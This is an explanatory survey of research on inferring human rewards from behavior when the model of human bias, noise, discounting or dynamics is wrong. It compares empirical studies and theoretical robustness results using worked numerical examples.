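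The last two columns come from a second method, which searches for the best-fitting weights instead of comparing four candidates. A match of 1 means the inferred weights are proportional to the true ones, and a score of 1 is the best possible drive. The practical difference is much smaller here, as the car scored 0.856 even with poorly inferred weights. The search also started from the true weights, an advantage no real learner would have.

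Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This would help only if the robot's model of them had the right degree of short-sightedness.

### What a wrong model costs

In a second set of tests, the learner assumed that every demonstrator was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. This assumption did far more harm than switching from one bias to another had done when the learner knew the bias. In some cases, the learner would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial probabilities.

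Marek's case shows how observing someone can make a learner's estimate of his values worse. Suppose the fun of the shortcut could be worth 0, 1 or 3, and the learner starts with equal probability on each. The true value is 1, but Marek takes the shortcut every day because his discount factor is 0.3. The learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and Boltzmann noise with β = 1. Under this model, he would take the shortcut on 77% of days if the fun were worth 3, but on only 31% if it were worth 1. After ten days, the learner rates a value of 3 as nearly 9,000 times as likely as a value of 1, and its log loss on the true value has risen from 1.1 to 9.1.

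The learner's advice has also become worse. At first, it expected the fun to be worth 1.33 on average, which makes the shortcut worth 6.7, so it would have recommended the road. Now it recommends the shortcut, which is a mistake if his interests are best judged with a discount factor of 0.9, as the learner assumes.

Log loss penalizes confident errors especially heavily, and the driving results show that a learner can learn little about the reward and still perform fairly well. In Chan and colleagues' tests, "worse than not inferring" therefore means that the learner's probabilities became less accurate, not that acting on them always led to worse results.

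They also found that a learner often did much better than the Boltzmann model if it knew the type of bias but was wrong about its strength. It could still do better even when it confused the two kinds of short-sightedness, mistaking a short horizon for a low discount factor or the reverse. Suppose the learner knows that Marek discounts steeply, but thinks his discount factor is 0.4 instead of 0.3. It then calculates that he values the shortcut at 2.4 plus the fun, and the road at 3.2, so it correctly concludes that the fun is worth 1 or 3. If it assumed a discount factor of 0.6, it would put the shortcut at 3.6 plus the fun and the road at 4.8, and would wrongly rule out 1. How large an error the learner can tolerate depends on how close the choices are.

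### Learning the planner instead of assuming it

Someone who knew people's biases could build them into the model. Shah and colleagues worried that nobody has a complete list, so they asked whether a neural network could learn the demonstrator's whole planner from data, including biases that no one had described.

Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that a demonstrator's reward and bias cannot both be learned from behavior without further assumptions, so Shah and colleagues assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way in similar environments. This is a strong assumption, because people may use different shortcuts for different tasks, but it still does not determine whether the demonstrator is maximizing a reward or minimizing its negative. They therefore tried two further assumptions, each with its own method.

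The *known-rewards method* assumes that the learner knows what the demonstrator wants in some tasks.

1. The network receives maps together with their true rewards, and training adjusts it until it reproduces the demonstrator's policies.
2. The network then stays fixed. For each new map, the learner adjusts a guessed reward function until the network's policy matches the demonstrator's.

The *optimal-start method* assumes instead that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

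1. The learner simulates a perfect chooser on random maps and trains the network to imitate it.
2. Using this network, it infers first guesses of the rewards behind the biased demonstrator's policies.
3. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit those policies better.

Both methods used a *value iteration network*, whose layers approximate the Bellman update. Training determines the details of the update, so the network can in principle represent many biases. The learner can also compute how a small change in the rewards would change the network's policy, which lets it work backward from policy to rewards.

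The maps were random 14 × 14 grids with walls and seven squares that gave positive or negative rewards. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. The six basic demonstrators were an optimal planner, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted planner, one that overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result, and one that underestimated it. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve in total. The learner received 8,000 complete policies from each demonstrator. In the known-rewards method, 7,000 of these came with their rewards.

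For comparison, Shah and colleagues trained the same network to imitate either a perfect chooser or a Boltzmann-rational one, then used it to infer rewards without changing it further. They scored every method by planning optimally with the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the achievable true reward the resulting plan earned. The table gives averages of their results, in percent. Its last row shows an exact planner they used as a benchmark.

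| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect chooser | 87 | 47 | 67.0 |
| Assume Boltzmann noise | 75 | 85 | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 89.5 |
| Learn the planner from an optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner, fixed near-optimal model | 96 | 48 | 71.9 |

Learning the planner did better on average overall, mostly because it adapted to the amount of noise, as the first two columns show. Without noise, it was no better on average than assuming a perfect chooser, even though five of the six demonstrators were biased. The optimal-start method was about as good as the better of the two fixed assumptions in each column, which is useful when the learner doesn't know how noisy someone is.

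The clearest evidence that a network had learned a bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. The known-rewards method recovered over 98% of the achievable reward from both the naive and the sophisticated discounter, compared with 77% and 75%, respectively, under the Boltzmann assumption.

Wrong assumptions about bias did little harm in the noiseless cases because the helper mainly needs to find the best square, go there and stay, and a biased demonstrator often ends up there too. Chan and colleagues' learner had to identify one reward function out of 64, so errors about the other rewards also counted. This difference in tasks may explain much of why the two papers reach different conclusions about how harmful a wrong model is.

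### Accurate predictions and useless rewards

Shah and colleagues also ran a version of the optimal-start method that skipped the optimal start. The network and the rewards began with no useful content, and training adjusted both together to fit the demonstrator's policies. They then tested how well each method predicted the demonstrator's actions on new grids, with the rewards in the same places but the walls moved. These are the results for the demonstrator that chose perfectly.

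| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Achievable reward recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
| Optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

Researchers normally compare methods by their predictions when no true reward function is available. Here, that comparison would have ranked the method that recovered almost none of the reward function first and the one that recovered almost all of it last.

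Training had improved only how well the network and rewards together matched the policies. It did not require a high number in the reward function to mean "this square is good". The rewards could therefore be encoded in a way that let this network predict where the demonstrator would go but that any other planner would interpret differently. The simplest example is a negated reward paired with a network that plans toward low numbers. The inferred rewards were useless to an ordinary optimal planner. When Shah and colleagues gave them to one, the result was the same 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators.

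Training the network first to plan optimally gives the reward numbers an initial meaning, because the network learns to go toward high rewards. Joint training can then adjust how it does so without having to create an encoding of reward from scratch. Joint training could still drift away from this meaning, but in these experiments it evidently did not drift far. The method depends on the demonstrator being fairly competent.

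The exact planner's accuracy in the last row is low because several actions are often equally good in a grid. A learner can correctly infer someone's destination and still fail to predict whether she will go up or right first. Predicting people's actions accurately, as when avoiding a pedestrian, may therefore require a different model from inferring what they want.

### The price of an approximate planner

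When the demonstrator was a perfect chooser, learners that used the flexible network recovered less reward than one that used an exact planner. The learner with an exact planner and a suitable model recovered 98.1% of the achievable reward, while the known-rewards method recovered 86.9%. For the optimal-start method, the paper's text gives 86.2%, but its results table assigns that figure to a variant that adjusts the network and the rewards in turn. The table gives 88.5% for the version that adjusts them together, which is how the paper defines the method. The margins of error are between 1 and 2 points, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion that using the network lost about a tenth of the reward.

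Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and that learners would need a compromise between flexible networks and specific knowledge of human biases. Their results support this for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner averaged 96% on them even though its fixed model was wrong about five of the six, so even a perfect method for learning biases could have added only about 4 points.

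For noisy demonstrators, the same planner averaged 48%, and the known-rewards method did far better despite its approximations. A learner with an exact planner and an adjustable noise level might have done well in both cases, but the experiments did not test one.

### Replacing the planner with more data

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, used the same grids but no approximate planner. Shah and colleagues had trained a network to predict behavior from rewards, then used it to infer rewards from behavior. Schwarzer and colleagues instead trained a network to predict rewards directly from behavior, with no built-in knowledge of planning. They trained it on 5,000 policies with known rewards and validated it on another 2,000.

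It recovered nearly all of the achievable reward from each of the twelve demonstrators, and always matched or beat the known-rewards method. The policies therefore contained enough information, but the 2019 learner lost some of it by approximating the planner and then searching for rewards through that approximation.

Schwarzer and colleagues also tested simulated robot arms, using demonstrations that a standard method would badly misinterpret. In one test, the demonstrating arm gestured toward an object's goal but never picked the object up. The learner inferred rewards from these gestures, and another arm trained on those rewards moved the object most of the way to its goal, scoring 0.82. An arm trained on the true rewards scored 0.90, while methods that imitated the gestures or assumed they were optimal scored no better than 0. Other demonstrators circled a point on the opposite side of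 the workspace from their real goal. This bias was severe but consistent, so the network could learn to reverse it.

They prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, this approach gets as much reward on average as the demonstrations allow. The proof assumes that new demonstrations come from the same distribution as the training data, with the same mixture of goals and biases. If people behave differently once the system is in use, the guarantee no longer applies.

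The approach can also need a lot of data. In the object-moving task with circling demonstrators, the score was 0.78 after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 reward values each, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 values each. With little data, the inferred rewards sometimes contained errors that the arm exploited instead of doing the task.

This method is hard to use on people mainly because it needs their true rewards for the training tasks. A simulator can supply any number of these. A researcher can sometimes assign people a goal, as Reddy and colleagues did with Lunar Lander, but must then assume that the biases people show in assigned tasks also affect the choices they make for themselves.

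### Models of limited planning

Other researchers have kept an explicit planner but limited its form. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people as planners who search only a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. This lets a learner infer a person's goal even when their plan fails or they have to turn back, without treating each wrong step as a separate random error.

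Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, jointly infer what each person wants and how much planning they do. Their example is someone in a maze who prefers one exit but goes to another when the path to the preferred exit is hard to find. The Boltzmann model can't explain this change if the path lengths stay the same, because its probabilities depend only on how good the options are, not on how hard they are to evaluate.

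In simulated mazes, Jacob and colleagues' model predicted 44% of the planners' moves, while a Boltzmann model predicted 20%. Their model also recovered almost exactly how far ahead each planner had searched. This was an easy test of the planner because the same model had generated the data. They attribute the remaining prediction errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards.

With real people, the advantage in prediction nearly disappeared. In human chess games, the model predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for the best comparable model. In a game where players described colors to each other, it did slightly better or slightly worse than a Boltzmann model, depending on how the researchers grouped the players. The inferred amounts of planning made sense, since they were higher for stronger chess players and for people with more time. But the players' goal in both games was obvious, so these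 experiments did not test whether the model helps a learner find out what people want.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models drivers who plan as though some objects on the road weren't there. In one simulation, a driver tended to overlook ice. Standard IRL could adjust the amount of noise, the discount factor and a bonus for driving on ice, but it still reproduced the driver's behavior poorly. The biased driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the IRL version mostly crossed one of them and sometimes failed to reach the goal.

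A learner might be able to detect this kind of misspecification, because the wrong model visibly fails to fit the behavior. The poor fit is partly due to IRL having only a few reward terms to adjust. A separate reward for every move would have allowed a closer fit.

Banerjee and colleagues then recovered the attention biases of 215 simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic, using 12 minutes of driving from each. In their simpler simulation, biases about traffic cones were easier to recover than biases about parked cars. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that even a driver with a strong tendency to overlook parked cars usually notices them, so the bias rarely shows in the driving. In all these tests, Banerjee and colleagues gave the learner the drivers' rewards. They did not infer rewards and attention together or test the method on people, leaving both to future work.

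### Real people on simulated roads

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) inferred rewards and planning depth from real people. In one task, 52 people guided a pedestrian across a road with traffic, and in the other, 47 people overtook cars on a highway. The model contained several planners that planned different distances ahead but shared one reward function. Another network learned how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

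| Method | Pedestrian actions predicted | Highway actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL with long-range planning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| IRL with varying planning depth | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Imitation without a reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

A better model of planning clearly improved the predictions of IRL, though direct imitation was still more accurate. The inferred rewards changed much less. Their correlation with the rewards from standard IRL was about 0.75 in the pedestrian task and 0.86 in the highway task. Rewards from repeated runs of the same method were only slightly more correlated in the pedestrian task, and about equally correlated in the highway task.

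The study's design helps explain this. Kim and colleagues first learned the rewards, giving every planning depth equal weight, and then fitted the weights for each situation. Better knowledge of when people plan ahead therefore could not change the estimate of what they wanted. The researchers had found that training the two parts separately gave better predictions than training them together.

There is also no way to tell which of the two sets of rewards is closer to the truth. Kim and colleagues checked the inferred planning depths against questionnaires. People whose inferred depth varied more reported less anxiety, but the correlation was weak (−0.30) and no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for task performance. More impulsive people changed their depth more near other vehicles in the highway task, with weaker evidence of the same pattern in the pedestrian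 task. These results suggest that the inferred depth reflects something real about the participants, but they don't test whether the inferred rewards are correct.

### Learning without a full planner

A learner may not need to describe the bias in detail. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) represents each demonstrator's mistakes as an individual deviation from a shared true reward function, and estimates the deviations together with the rewards. The method suits groups whose members make different mistakes, but it can't distinguish a mistake that everyone shares from a real preference.

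Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace the planner with a limit on how much value each demonstrator loses. Suppose the learner knows only that Marek's usual route is worth at most 1 less to him than the best one, judged with γ = 0.9. If he always takes the shortcut, it is worth 5.4 plus the fun and the road is worth 7.2, so the fun must be worth at least 0.8. This rules out 0 and keeps both 1 and 3, whatever the reason for his choice. But the limit is itself a normative assumption. If someone sets it at 0.5, the fun must be worth at least 1.3, and the learner rejects the true value of 1.

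Almost all these methods also assume that the demonstrator's planner stays the same. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a demonstrator who is still learning, and points out that earlier work on human suboptimality treats the person's policy as fixed. If Marek takes the shortcut for a month, falls several times and switches to the road, a value learner that assumes a fixed planner has to average the two periods or conclude that his tastes have changed, when he may have enjoyed the shortcut just as much throughout and only learned how often he falls.

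## How errors in the human model carry over into the inferred reward

Greta is restoring an old motorbike and will finish it in three weeks. Her discount factor is 0.5 per week, and a finished motorbike in three weeks is as attractive to her as a reward of 1 now. The finished motorbike is therefore worth 8 to her, because 0.5³ × 8 = 1. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 solves 0.9³ × G = 1 for the motorbike's value, G, and infers that it is worth 1.37. If a buyer offered a price worth 2 to her when she finished, an assistant that relied on the learner's estimate would sell the motorbike, and she would lose 6.

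In this example, a better model gives a better estimate. A learner that assumed 0.55 would infer 6.0, and one that assumed 0.51 would infer 7.5. The error also grows with the delay. For a goal thirty weeks away, even the learner that assumed 0.51 would infer little more than half the true value.

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human behavior, so value learning depends on whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward function. Two groups of researchers have studied this question mathematically and reached seemingly opposite conclusions.

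### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate use two planners to describe the problem. The demonstrator's actual planner is g, and the learner's human model is f. If the demonstrator's reward function is R, the learner observes the policy g(R) and settles on some R′ for which f(R′) = g(R). The model f tolerates g if, for every R, every such R′ is equivalent to R. "Equivalent" can mean that R and R′ have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate also require that f can produce every policy that g can, because a learner might do anything when it sees behavior that its model rules out.

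Suppose the learner's model, f, meets the chosen standard when it is correct. They prove that f then tolerates Greta's actual way of planning, g, exactly when she behaves as f predicts for a reward function equivalent to her own.

The table gives the consequences for the three standard models. Where it gives a condition, the condition is both necessary and sufficient.

| Human model | Recovers the best policies if | Recovers the ranking of all policies if |
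|---|---|---|
| Perfect chooser | The model is exactly right | Never, except in a trivial environment |
| Boltzmann rationality | The most frequent actions are always the best ones | The only possible error is in the noise level |
| Causal entropy | (No simple condition known) | The only possible error is in the weight on randomness |

A learner that assumes people always choose optimally treats every action it sees as one of the best. If Nadia stays up to watch an episode on one evening in a hundred, the learner has to conclude that sleep and television are equally good. Even one mistake therefore changes which actions the learner considers best.

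The Boltzmann model tolerates much larger errors. A learner that uses it gives the highest value to the most frequent action, and the exact percentages don't affect which policy comes out best. If Nadia went to bed on 51% of evenings, for any reason, the learner would still conclude that she should sleep. When cliffhangers tempt her, she watches on 73% of evenings, so the learner wrongly concludes that she should watch.

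A learner can identify the best option and still get the rest of the ranking wrong. Suppose that sleep is worth 1 to Nadia, a novel 0.5 and television 0, and that she sleeps on 60% of evenings, watches television on 30% and reads on 10%. The learner correctly puts sleep first but ranks television above the novel.

A learner can recover the whole ranking only if the noise level is also the same in every state. Suppose Greta makes one decision each morning and one each evening. A wrong choice lowers her reward by 1 in the morning and by 2 in the evening. She is alert in the morning, with β = 2, and tired in the evening, with β = 0.5. Her log odds of choosing correctly are then 2 in the morning and 1 in the evening. A learner that assumes a constant β identifies the right choice in both cases but infers that the morning decision matters twice as much as the evening one, when it matters half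 as much. An assistant that used this estimate to help with only the more important decision each day would help with the morning one.

Even confusing one standard noise model with the other can lead a learner to infer the wrong reward. Suppose a person can go to a cafe with one dish, worth 1, or a cafe with three dishes, each worth 0. Under the causal entropy model with a weight of 1 on randomness, being able to choose at random among three dishes adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the value of the second cafe. She goes there 52% of the time, so a Boltzmann learner infers that it is the better one.

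In their 2024 synthesis, Skalse and Abate explain why tolerance for a wrong noise level probably isn't unique to these models. Changing β has the same effect on behavior as multiplying all the rewards by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking. A continuous model can't be completely insensitive to the scale of rewards. If it were, shrinking any reward function toward zero would leave the policy unchanged, so every reward function would have to produce the same policy as no reward at all.

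### Small errors about time and cause

Greta's learner had the wrong discount factor, an error that the standard models aren't robust to. Skalse and Abate prove that if a model ignores potential shaping, as models with exponential discounting normally do, a wrong discount factor removes any guarantee of finding the best policies. The only exception is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next. Wrong dynamics also remove the guarantee for any model that depends only on the average reward of each action, which includes every model based on Q-values.

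These results concern exact equivalence. In the 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor or nearly correct dynamics would still lead to a similar ranking of policies, but left the question for later work. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved instead that even an arbitrarily small error in either can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

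Suppose two ferry passengers plan as though the sea were calm on 50% of days, but the learner assumes they plan for 51%. One passenger gets a reward of 1 from any crossing. The other gets −99 from a calm crossing and 101 from a rough one. At 50%, a crossing is worth 1 on average to both of them, so they take the ferry equally often, and the learner has to reach the same conclusion about both. At 51%, a crossing is worth 1 on average to the first passenger and −1 to the second, so the learner's conclusion is wrong about at least one of them.

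The same thing happens if the learner assumes 50.1%, but the second passenger's rewards must then be −999 and 1,001. The possible error does not shrink as the model improves, but the reward functions that cause it become more extreme. A wrong discount factor has a similar effect through shaped rewards like those that fitted Tomas's visits to the gym.

Larger errors about the dynamics can distort the inferred reward even when the true rewards are ordinary. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery grid on which a step to the right goes straight or veers off along either diagonal, with equal probability. Suppose one person gets 1 for any move toward the right, while another gets −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both average 1 per step to the right on the slippery grid. But if the rewards for moving left are the negatives of these, the two people want to go in opposite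 directions when the floor is dry.

A learner with prior information about the rewards may avoid these problems. For instance, if only one step in the environment carries a reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so a wrong discount factor does no harm. Skalse and Abate point out that a guarantee can hold for a set of likely reward functions even if it fails in general. If the true reward function has a 95% chance of being in that set and the learner chooses only from the set, the learner succeeds with at least 95% probability.

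### Measuring how wrong an inferred reward is

To study small errors, Skalse and Abate needed a measure of how far apart two reward functions are. The ordinary distance between the numbers is misleading. Multiplying a reward function by a million moves it a long way without changing what anyone should do, while 0.001 and −0.001 are close together but recommend opposite actions. They therefore used *STARC metrics*, short for "standardised reward comparison". The version in their theorems works as follows:

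1. Consider all the reward functions that differ from the original only by potential shaping and by moving reward among the possible outcomes of an action. Take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
2. Divide it by its length (the square root of that sum), so that scale no longer matters.
3. Do the same for the other reward function, and take half the ordinary distance between the two results.

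A distance of 0 means that the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Any reward function that favors some policies over others is 0.5 away from one that values all policies equally. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.71 apart by this definition, although Skalse and Abate give the figure as 0.5.

If the STARC distance between the true and inferred reward functions is small, switching to a policy that scores at least as high under the inferred reward loses at most a small fraction of the gap in true reward between the best and worst policies. A large distance means that some switch of this kind loses a large fraction of that gap. Skalse and Abate prove that any other measure with both properties differs from the STARC distance by at most constant factors.

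This standard is demanding. The learner that inferred Nadia preferred television to the novel identified the best policy, but its reward function is 0.56 away from hers. If it persuaded her to put down the novel and watch television, she would lose 0.5, half the gap between her best and worst options.

Skalse and Abate find that if the discount factor or the dynamics are wrong at all, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. That is no better than ignoring the behavior and assuming every demonstrator is indifferent, which would also give a distance of 0.5 from the truth. The bound comes from pairs of reward functions like those of the ferry passengers, which can be as much as 1 apart. When they are, any single answer is at least 0.5 away from one of the two.

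They also considered any small difference between the demonstrator's policy and the model's, including error from estimating the policy from a limited number of observations. A small difference in policy guarantees a small error in the reward only if the model assigns clearly different policies to very different reward functions, and no continuous model does. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 picks tea 50.25% of the time at β = 1, and someone with the opposite preference picks it 49.75% of the time. A change of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference.

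Skalse and Abate are not very worried by examples like this, because the people in them hardly care either way. But they show that ruling out small rewards is not enough, because large rewards can cancel. If someone gets 1,000 for going to bed and −2,000 for the following morning, and gives the morning half weight, the two cancel and don't affect her choices. A minimum size would therefore have to apply to what remains of the reward after the first step of the STARC calculation. A maximum would also be needed, because someone with very strong preferences almost never reveals how she ranks her second and third choices. With both limits, a small enough change in the policy leads to only a small error in the reward under the Boltzmann model.

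### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They assume the reward function has a known form with one or more unknown parameters, θ. The learner picks the θ that makes the observed choices most probable under its model of the human. They measure the error in the reward as the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true one.

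They measure the error in the model by its *KL divergence* from the demonstrator's policy. This is the average of ln(p/q) over the person's choices, where p is the real probability of a choice and q is the probability the model gives it under the true θ. For example, when cliffhangers tempt Nadia, she watches on 73% of evenings, while a Boltzmann model with her true rewards predicts 27%. The divergence is 0.73 × ln(0.73/0.27) + 0.27 × ln(0.27/0.73), or 0.46.

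Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that a nearly perfect human model can still lead to a badly wrong inference. Suppose a person can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and θ is her favorite setting. She chooses as the Boltzmann model predicts, with one exception: if her favorite is close to 0, she is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting within a trillionth of 1. The model is still almost perfect, because she lands in that narrow range less than once in a thousand tries. But if the only recorded choice is 1, the learner infers that her favorite is near 1, which is as wrong as possible. They prove that one can construct a demonstrator like this for any model and any record of continuous actions.

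They consider such cases unlikely, with good reason, because the construction starts with the record and then gives the demonstrator a bias toward exactly the actions in it. A long new record from the same person would consist almost entirely of ordinary settings, so the learner would usually infer something close to the right reward.

The hopeful theorem requires *strong log-concavity*. This means that if one plots the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve bends downward everywhere, by at least some amount c. Under this assumption,

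average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

The reason is easiest to see with unlimited data, when the learner infers the θ that minimizes its average log loss. Because this loss has curvature of at least c, it is higher at the true θ by at least c/2 times the squared distance between the two values of θ. This difference cannot exceed the divergence, which is the gap between the log loss at the true θ and the lowest log loss any prediction could achieve. The argument needs log-concavity only for the learner's model, although Hong and colleagues assume it for the demonstrator as well.

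Nadia's case shows how useful the bound can be. Let θ be how much more sleep is worth to her than television, and suppose the learner knows that θ lies between −1 and 1. The true value of θ is 1, and c is 0.197.

| Pull of the cliffhanger | Inferred θ | Divergence | Bound on squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.46 | 4.7 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0042 | 0.042 | 0.04 |

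The bound is useless when the pull is strong, because the squared error can never exceed 4 anyway, but it is small and almost exact when the pull is weak. The bound applies to the squared error, so the error itself falls more slowly than the divergence. In the second row of the table, the divergence is about 110 times smaller than in the first, but the error is only 10 times smaller.

The bounds also depend on what the learner knows about θ beforehand. If θ could lie anywhere between −5 and 5, c would fall to 0.0066 and both bounds would be about 30 times larger, because very strong preferences are hard to tell apart.

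Log-concavity can fail in simple environments. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, a person at a junction can go up to reach either of two prizes, worth θ and 10 − θ, or go elsewhere for a prize worth 6. She should go up only if θ is below 4 or above 6. If she often goes up, θ = 2 and θ = 8 therefore fit her behavior equally well, and θ = 5 fits it worse. Hong and colleagues regard log-concavity as a natural property of many policies, but they don't show how common it is.

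They also studied wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics, the errors behind Skalse and Abate's most pessimistic results, and proved that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the size of either error. For two discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, it is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)).

The proportionality is reassuring, but the limit can be very large. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it is about 670. Nadia's strong temptation completely misled the learner with a divergence of only 0.46.

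### From simulated pilots to ten real ones

Hong and colleagues then tested whether the reward error stays small in practice. In small grids, simulated demonstrators could travel to a goal with an unknown value or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Some underestimated how often their moves would go astray, which made them too inclined to head for the goal. Others discounted the future too steeply, which made them too inclined to stop at the waypoint. In each case, a small divergence led to a small error in the inferred value of the goal. The same false belief about the dynamics caused a larger reward error in some grids than in others, but it also caused a larger divergence in those grids. The divergence therefore predicted the reward error better than the size of the false belief did.

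The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game Reddy and colleagues had also used. The unknown parameter was the horizontal position of the landing pad, a number between 0 and 1. Some simulated pilots were wrong about how strongly the engines would push the spacecraft sideways, and others had not finished learning to play.

For the test with people, ten people played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was not in the middle. Nobody can observe a person's exact policy, so Hong and colleagues trained a policy to imitate the ten people's combined games and treated it as the true demonstrator. The learner's model was a mixture that followed this imitation with probability α and a near-optimal player otherwise. As α increased, the divergence and the error in the inferred position both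 fell. A second version kept the learner's model near-optimal and mixed the demonstrator's policy instead, with similar results.

The study shows that errors like those of real players don't necessarily make reward inference collapse suddenly. It is weaker evidence that better human models will lead to better inferred rewards outside the laboratory. As α rises, the learner's model moves straight toward the demonstrator and matches it exactly at α = 1, so the error in the inferred reward would be expected to fall by the end. Researchers trying to improve a model of real people don't have the correct model to mix in. They may correct one bias and miss another that had been canceling it, which would make their model worse.

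Using an imitation as the demonstrator also makes the task easier. The policy trained on ten people's games may have lost habits that only one or two of them had, and any behavior the training method could not capture. The study did not test whether the learner could infer where an individual player was trying to land from that player's own games.

The learner had to infer only one number, the location of the landing pad. The method assumed that the player wanted to land safely on a pad, so the learner could be wrong only about where the pad was. It could not have inferred that the player enjoyed crashing, even though many of the games ended in crashes.

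### Why the two groups disagree

The two groups' theorems do not contradict each other, because they concern different guarantees.

| | Skalse and Abate | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rewards | Any value for any step | A known form with unknown parameters and a maximum size |
| Reward functions that fit the data | Usually many | Exactly one |
| Error in the reward | Difference in how it ranks policies | Squared distance between parameters |
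| When the guarantee must hold | For every reward function and every answer that fits | On average over the data a demonstrator produces |

The ferry example depends on the passenger who gets −99 from calm crossings and 101 from rough ones. If it were known in advance that a crossing has the same value θ in any weather, the learner could not confuse her with the other passenger, and an error of one percentage point in the forecast would do no harm. Hong and colleagues' results are encouraging largely because the form of the reward is known in advance.

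The same error can also look small or large depending on the measure. Suppose a detour to a goal is worthwhile only if the goal is worth more than 2. If its true value is 2.05 and the learner infers 1.95, the squared error is 0.01. But the learner recommends skipping the detour, and if this is the only choice, the STARC distance is 1. The person's loss is very small compared with the value of the goal, but it is the entire difference between her two options.

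Skalse and Abate criticize Hong and colleagues for using the ordinary distance between reward functions, for assuming that only one reward function fits the data, and for leaving log-concavity mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues list these points as limitations themselves. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their own analysis is worst-case, so a single strange reward function can remove a guarantee.

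Both groups warn that an inferred reward function may fail in a new environment. Hong and colleagues write that some environments magnify small errors in the reward, so they cannot bound how badly a policy might perform without knowing which environment it will run in.

The hopeful results are the better guide when the things a person could want are roughly known in advance, as when a robot arm has to infer which of several cups someone is reaching for. Chan and colleagues found that a roughly correct model of a bias often works well, which fits this view because their learner had only 64 reward functions to consider. The pessimistic results matter more for a system that has to infer what people want in general, because nobody can write a short list of parameters that is certain to include everything people value.

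Even in the hopeful case, researchers can't easily check how good their model is, because the divergence compares the model with the person's behavior at the true θ, which the learner has to infer. To measure the divergence, researchers need tasks with known goals.

### Mistakes a learner could make with ordinary data

An error in the human model that counts as small in a theorem may not look small in practice. Steinhardt and Evans describe mistakes a learner could easily make about people's actions, information and plans.

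The learner may wrongly believe that an option is available to someone. Suppose Greta drives to work every day because the railway line is closed, but the learner believes that she could take the train. If her reward for driving were only 1 higher than for taking the train, a Boltzmann-rational person in her position would have a 0.2% chance of driving twenty days in a row. If it were 5 higher, the chance would be 87%. The learner therefore infers that she strongly dislikes trains, and it becomes more certain every day. When the line reopens, an assistant that relied on this estimate would not suggest the train. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, which found that errors about the available options can be catastrophic.

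It can also be hard to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of what he values depends on what happened in his mind, which the video doesn't show. A learner that uses ready-made software to label actions takes on that software's assumptions about such cases.

A learner that assumes perfect memory may conclude that someone who keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them likes resetting passwords. If someone takes a drug that doesn't work, she may believe that it does, she may have picked up the wrong bottle, or she may want its side effects. Each explanation implies something different about her preferences.

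Records of behavior can also leave out the reason for it. A website's logs may show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam she passes or the internship she gets as a result. A learner with only the logs could conclude that she reads the notes for pleasure.

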